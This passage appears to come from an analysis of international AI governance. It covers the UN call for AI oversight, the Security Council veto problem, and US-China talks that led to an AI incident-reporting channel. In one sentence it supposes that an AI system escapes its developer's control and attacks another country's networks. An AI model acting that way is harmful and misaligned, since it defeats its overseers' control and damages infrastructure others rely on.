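On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Guterres cannot impose such a framework. The United States and China both have a veto in the Security Council, so either could block any penalty that depended on the Council, which is the problem Baruch tried to remove.

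The two rivals have made more progress in direct talks, though they started with little. Their officials discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

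ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs, but says analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

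An incident channel helps both sides and requires little of either, much like the warnings that rival developers exchange about copied models. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese networks, a quick call from Washington could keep Beijing from thinking the attack was deliberate. The channel does not change what either country gains by racing, and the agreement contains no limit on training or deployment. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each government would have to tell the other.
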